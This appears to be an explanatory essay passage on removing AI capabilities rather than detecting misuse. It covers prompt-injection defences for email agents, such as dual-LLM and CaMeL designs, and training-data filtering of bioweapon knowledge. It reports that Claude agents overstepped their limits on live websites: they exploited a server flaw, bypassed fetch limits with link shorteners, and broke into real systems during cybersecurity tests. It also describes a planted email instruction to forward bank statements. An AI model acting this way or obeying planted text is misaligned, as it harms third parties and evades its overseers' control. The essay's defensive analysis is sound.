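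Medicare requires approval for regular non-emergency ambulance rides, a real case that resembles the implant. An evaluation that CMS cites found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths after the rule began, although reviewers had refused some patients. Such outcome data are more useful than an approval rate because they also cover patients for whom no one requested approval.

To find out which kind of check it has, an insurer can suspend the check for a random group of doctors and count how many more treatments they order. Clinicians would then read a sample of the records to see how many of the additional patients met the criteria. CMS could do this in the WISeR states for steroid injections, where the drop in use has already shrunk by more than half.

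## Taking abilities away from AI systems instead of detecting misuse

The developer of an AI system faces a choice like the insurer's. It can let the system do something risky and add a classifier that tries to catch each misuse, or it can take the ability away so that nobody has to judge each case. The stakes are higher now that language models work as *agents*, which use tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. A chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, but an agent can also send messages, delete files or spend money.

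### Instructions hidden in an email

Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise last night's messages. One of them, from a stranger, includes a line telling the assistant to forward her bank statements to an outside address. The language model receives her request and the stranger's email as one stream of text and may treat that line as an instruction. This is a *prompt injection*, an attempt to change what a model does by planting text in material it will process.

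One defence is a detector, a classifier that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. Suppose a company's assistants read a million emails a day, including 100 attacks, and the detector correctly classifies 99 percent of attacks and 99 percent of genuine emails. It blocks 99 attacks and about 10,000 genuine emails, and one attack gets through. Detectors also tend to fail against determined attackers. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, conclude that detectors make attacks harder but cannot guarantee that every attack is stopped. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to be reliably safe as long as both the agent and its defences depend on the current kind of language model.

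The assistant could instead ask its user to approve every action, but this only hands the decision to a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users will approve unsafe actions, and that non-experts won't understand many computer commands.

### Designs in which planted text cannot act

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Nobody then has to decide whether a particular email is an attack. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and four of them are fairly simple.

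| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a step, such as the wording of an email |
| Map and reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only, say, yes or no | Get its own document put in the wrong pile |
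| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request after the model has turned it into a database query, and only then does the model write its reply | Influence the query but not the reply |

Another design, called *dual LLM*, uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, ordinary software stores the address under a label. The privileged model can then issue a command such as "send the report to the address under this label", and the software fills in the real address when it runs the command.

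CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this idea to its limit by having the model write a computer program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". It works as follows:

1. Using only the user's request, the model writes a program with three lines. They read today's calendar, have a second model format the entries, and email the result to John Doe's address.
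2. Software runs the first line and fetches the calendar, in which an attacker may have planted an entry.
3. Software passes the entries to the second model, which has no tools. The planted entry may mislead this model, but the model can only return text.
4. Software emails that text to the address in the program.

The planted entry cannot add a recipient or open another file, because no line of the program does either. It can still change the schedule that John Doe receives. The program shows which values come from outside text and where they go, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think tracing them could make human checks more efficient. For instance, the user could be asked to read only messages that contain a stranger's words.

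### What an agent loses

These designs reduce an agent's usefulness most when its next step depends on what it has just read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because a stranger's message should rarely determine which steps the assistant takes. An assistant that tidies files loses more, since it often has to see the result of one command before choosing the next. An agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at the results and decide to run another query. Software limited to a fixed list of actions refuses any reasonable request that its designers did not foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reached these judgments by reasoning through ten example applications, so they can identify where agents lose usefulness but not how much.

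Some requests require the assistant to do what a stranger's text asks. For example, if the user says "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting", the sender's email has to determine what the assistant searches for. A fixed plan stops the assistant from sending the answer to anyone else, but it doesn't help if the sender is the attacker and has asked about a confidential project, so someone must still decide what the sender may know.

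Each design also requires its designers to decide which sources to trust. An email assistant can trust its user and distrust incoming messages. A shop's chatbot cannot trust its customers, but it can mostly trust the company's own documents. There may be too many of these to check by hand, though the company could probably find out which employee had planted malicious text. Designers decide once for each kind of source instead of once for each text, which makes it easier to decide carefully. However, an attacker who gets into a trusted source gets past the whole design.

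Detection still makes sense where mistakes are easy to undo. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest that detecting and responding to trouble can suit projects where such defenses are cheap to build and there is time to step in. If planted text makes an assistant put an email in the wrong folder, the user can move it back. But she cannot take back bank statements once they are sent, so the assistant should not be able to send them to an address it found in a stranger's message.

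### Cutting off the internet

Agents can also do damage when no attacker is involved. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models acted improperly on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact.

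According to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents. The company also acknowledged that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, is not yet enough for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer.

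Anthropic had already tried detection. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These behaviors are relatively clear to look for, because a model in a closed test has no reason to be online. The October cases involved agents whose tasks required them to search the web. A classifier for those cases would have to distinguish between proper and improper uses of the same tool, and whether a model should submit a form depends on what the form is for. Removing the internet connection makes that judgment unnecessary.

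Taking away internet access works only if the connection is actually off. In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests that had also been online, and the fourth incident emerged only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and found no other incidents as serious. Checking whether a test environment can reach the internet takes much less work than such a search.

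The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave models internet access. In 9 of its 43 test runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The developers' usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

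Offline evaluations are less informative. Customers use agents on the live web, and a test on copied or simulated websites may miss what a model would do there. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the improper actions occurred in internal use as well as in tests, while the suspension covers internal evaluations. Anthropic also has to decide when its control is good enough to reconnect the evaluations, and it will have less experience of live use to base that decision on.

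### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Some of the text that language models are trained on could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer can leave this knowledge in the model and use a classifier to screen each request. Because dangerous requests are rare, the classifier can block more harmless requests than dangerous ones.

A request classifier also works only when the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it without the classifier and train it further. For these models, the safeguard has to be in the model itself.

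In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out of models from the start by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Software first searched every document for terms on a list drawn from some 24,000 biology texts, and about 92 percent of documents passed without further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then read the rest and decide which to remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

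A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list had flagged, about one document in twelve. In the last phase of training, the stricter version removed 9.4 percent of documents, compared with 5.0 percent with the classifier, so the classifier would have kept nearly half of the deleted documents.

Filtering training data still means classifying documents one by one, and it makes many mistakes. But a wrongly flagged document is only one of hundreds of millions that the model could have learned from, whereas a wrongly flagged request leaves a person without an answer. The developer can therefore accept many false alarms in order to miss very little, and it does this filtering before anyone uses the model.

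The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not see the possible answers side by side, but they matched an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

Filtering showed its clearest advantage when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. They trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 training steps, whereas people can consistently undo earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after training, within several hundred. One of those earlier safeguards soon failed even when the further training used ordinary encyclopaedia text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount.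 They think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training material, since the biology texts and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to put together.

### Knowledge that comes back

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. When the researchers supplied a scientific paper's summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such text helped, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. An agent with a search tool could look up much of what its training left out.

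O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find dangerous text with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is less convincing if the model is an agent that can also explain what it finds and combine it with other sources. A developer that filters the training data and then connects the model to the open web has moved the decision from the training data to the search results, so filtering and internet access need to be considered together.

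Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not bad behaviour. Other teams that removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but need no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. They also tried mixing false biology into the training data. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions it was meant to make them fail.

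The experiments used text-only models that were far smaller than today's leading ones and had no training in following instructions. The tests also could not show whether losing one training document in twelve had harmed the models in less obvious ways.

### Where elimination ranks among safeguards

Safety engineers rank safeguards in an order that starts with designing the hazard out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies this order to the most capable AI models. It puts measures that act on the training data first, followed by changes to the model, then to the system around it, and then to the wider environment. Casper, who ran many of the filtering experiments, also worked on this paper.

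According to Ziosi and colleagues, a measure can rank first and still not work. The ranking is based on the assumption that a safeguard built into a product will keep working, while an added one may fail. For AI, whether this holds depends on what the developer wants to remove. Filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring scientific knowledge, but not from developing toxic tendencies. Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of *unlearning*, in which the developer tries to erase an ability after training. It resembles removal, but users can often bring the ability back, and a developer may release a model in the mistaken belief that the ability is gone for good.

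Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also call eliminating hazards the first line of defence, but they are more pessimistic about dangerous knowledge. They argue that the training data is too large for developers to design such knowledge out completely. The filtering experiments only partly support this. The filter used little computing, and its share of the total should shrink for larger models, which need more computing to learn from each document. But no filter catches every document, so they are probably right that developers cannot remove dangerous knowledge completely.

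More broadly, they criticise *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Developers tend to base these on tests of a finished model that found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A safety case that started earlier in a model's development would have to cover what the developer left out of the training data and which tools it withheld from the model.

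Companies' own frameworks mostly specify what happens when a model reaches a certain level of danger. Ziosi and colleagues find that some call for withholding the model or stopping its development, which is the most complete form of removal. Others, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, call for further safeguards. Companies apply the levels so differently that outsiders have difficulty comparing their choices.

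### Rivals and legitimate users

A company that removes an ability may lose customers to one that keeps it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some releases and paused some training, "but neither is stopping". The pauses show that companies will accept some delay, but not how much business they would give up. Competition probably matters less for filtering biology out of training data, which cost little and did not lower general test scores, than for restricting agents. Customers pay for agents that can do many different things, and the secure designs rule some of those things out.

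If one developer filters its data and another doesn't, a person seeking dangerous knowledge can use the second developer's model. Request classifiers have the same limitation, which is a reason for rules that cover every developer, whichever safeguard they choose.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it. Virology that could help a weapon-maker also helps a vaccine researcher, and a filtered model lacks that knowledge for both, while a request classifier may be able to tell them apart. A filtered model can still use information that someone supplies. This is a weakness of filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could take advantage of it by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

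The company would then have to judge each user instead of each request, much as a gold card replaces decisions about patients with a decision about their doctor. It would make far fewer decisions and could check credentials properly, but it might refuse a scientist at a little-known university and approve an impostor with good paperwork. This does not work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can connect it to their own database.
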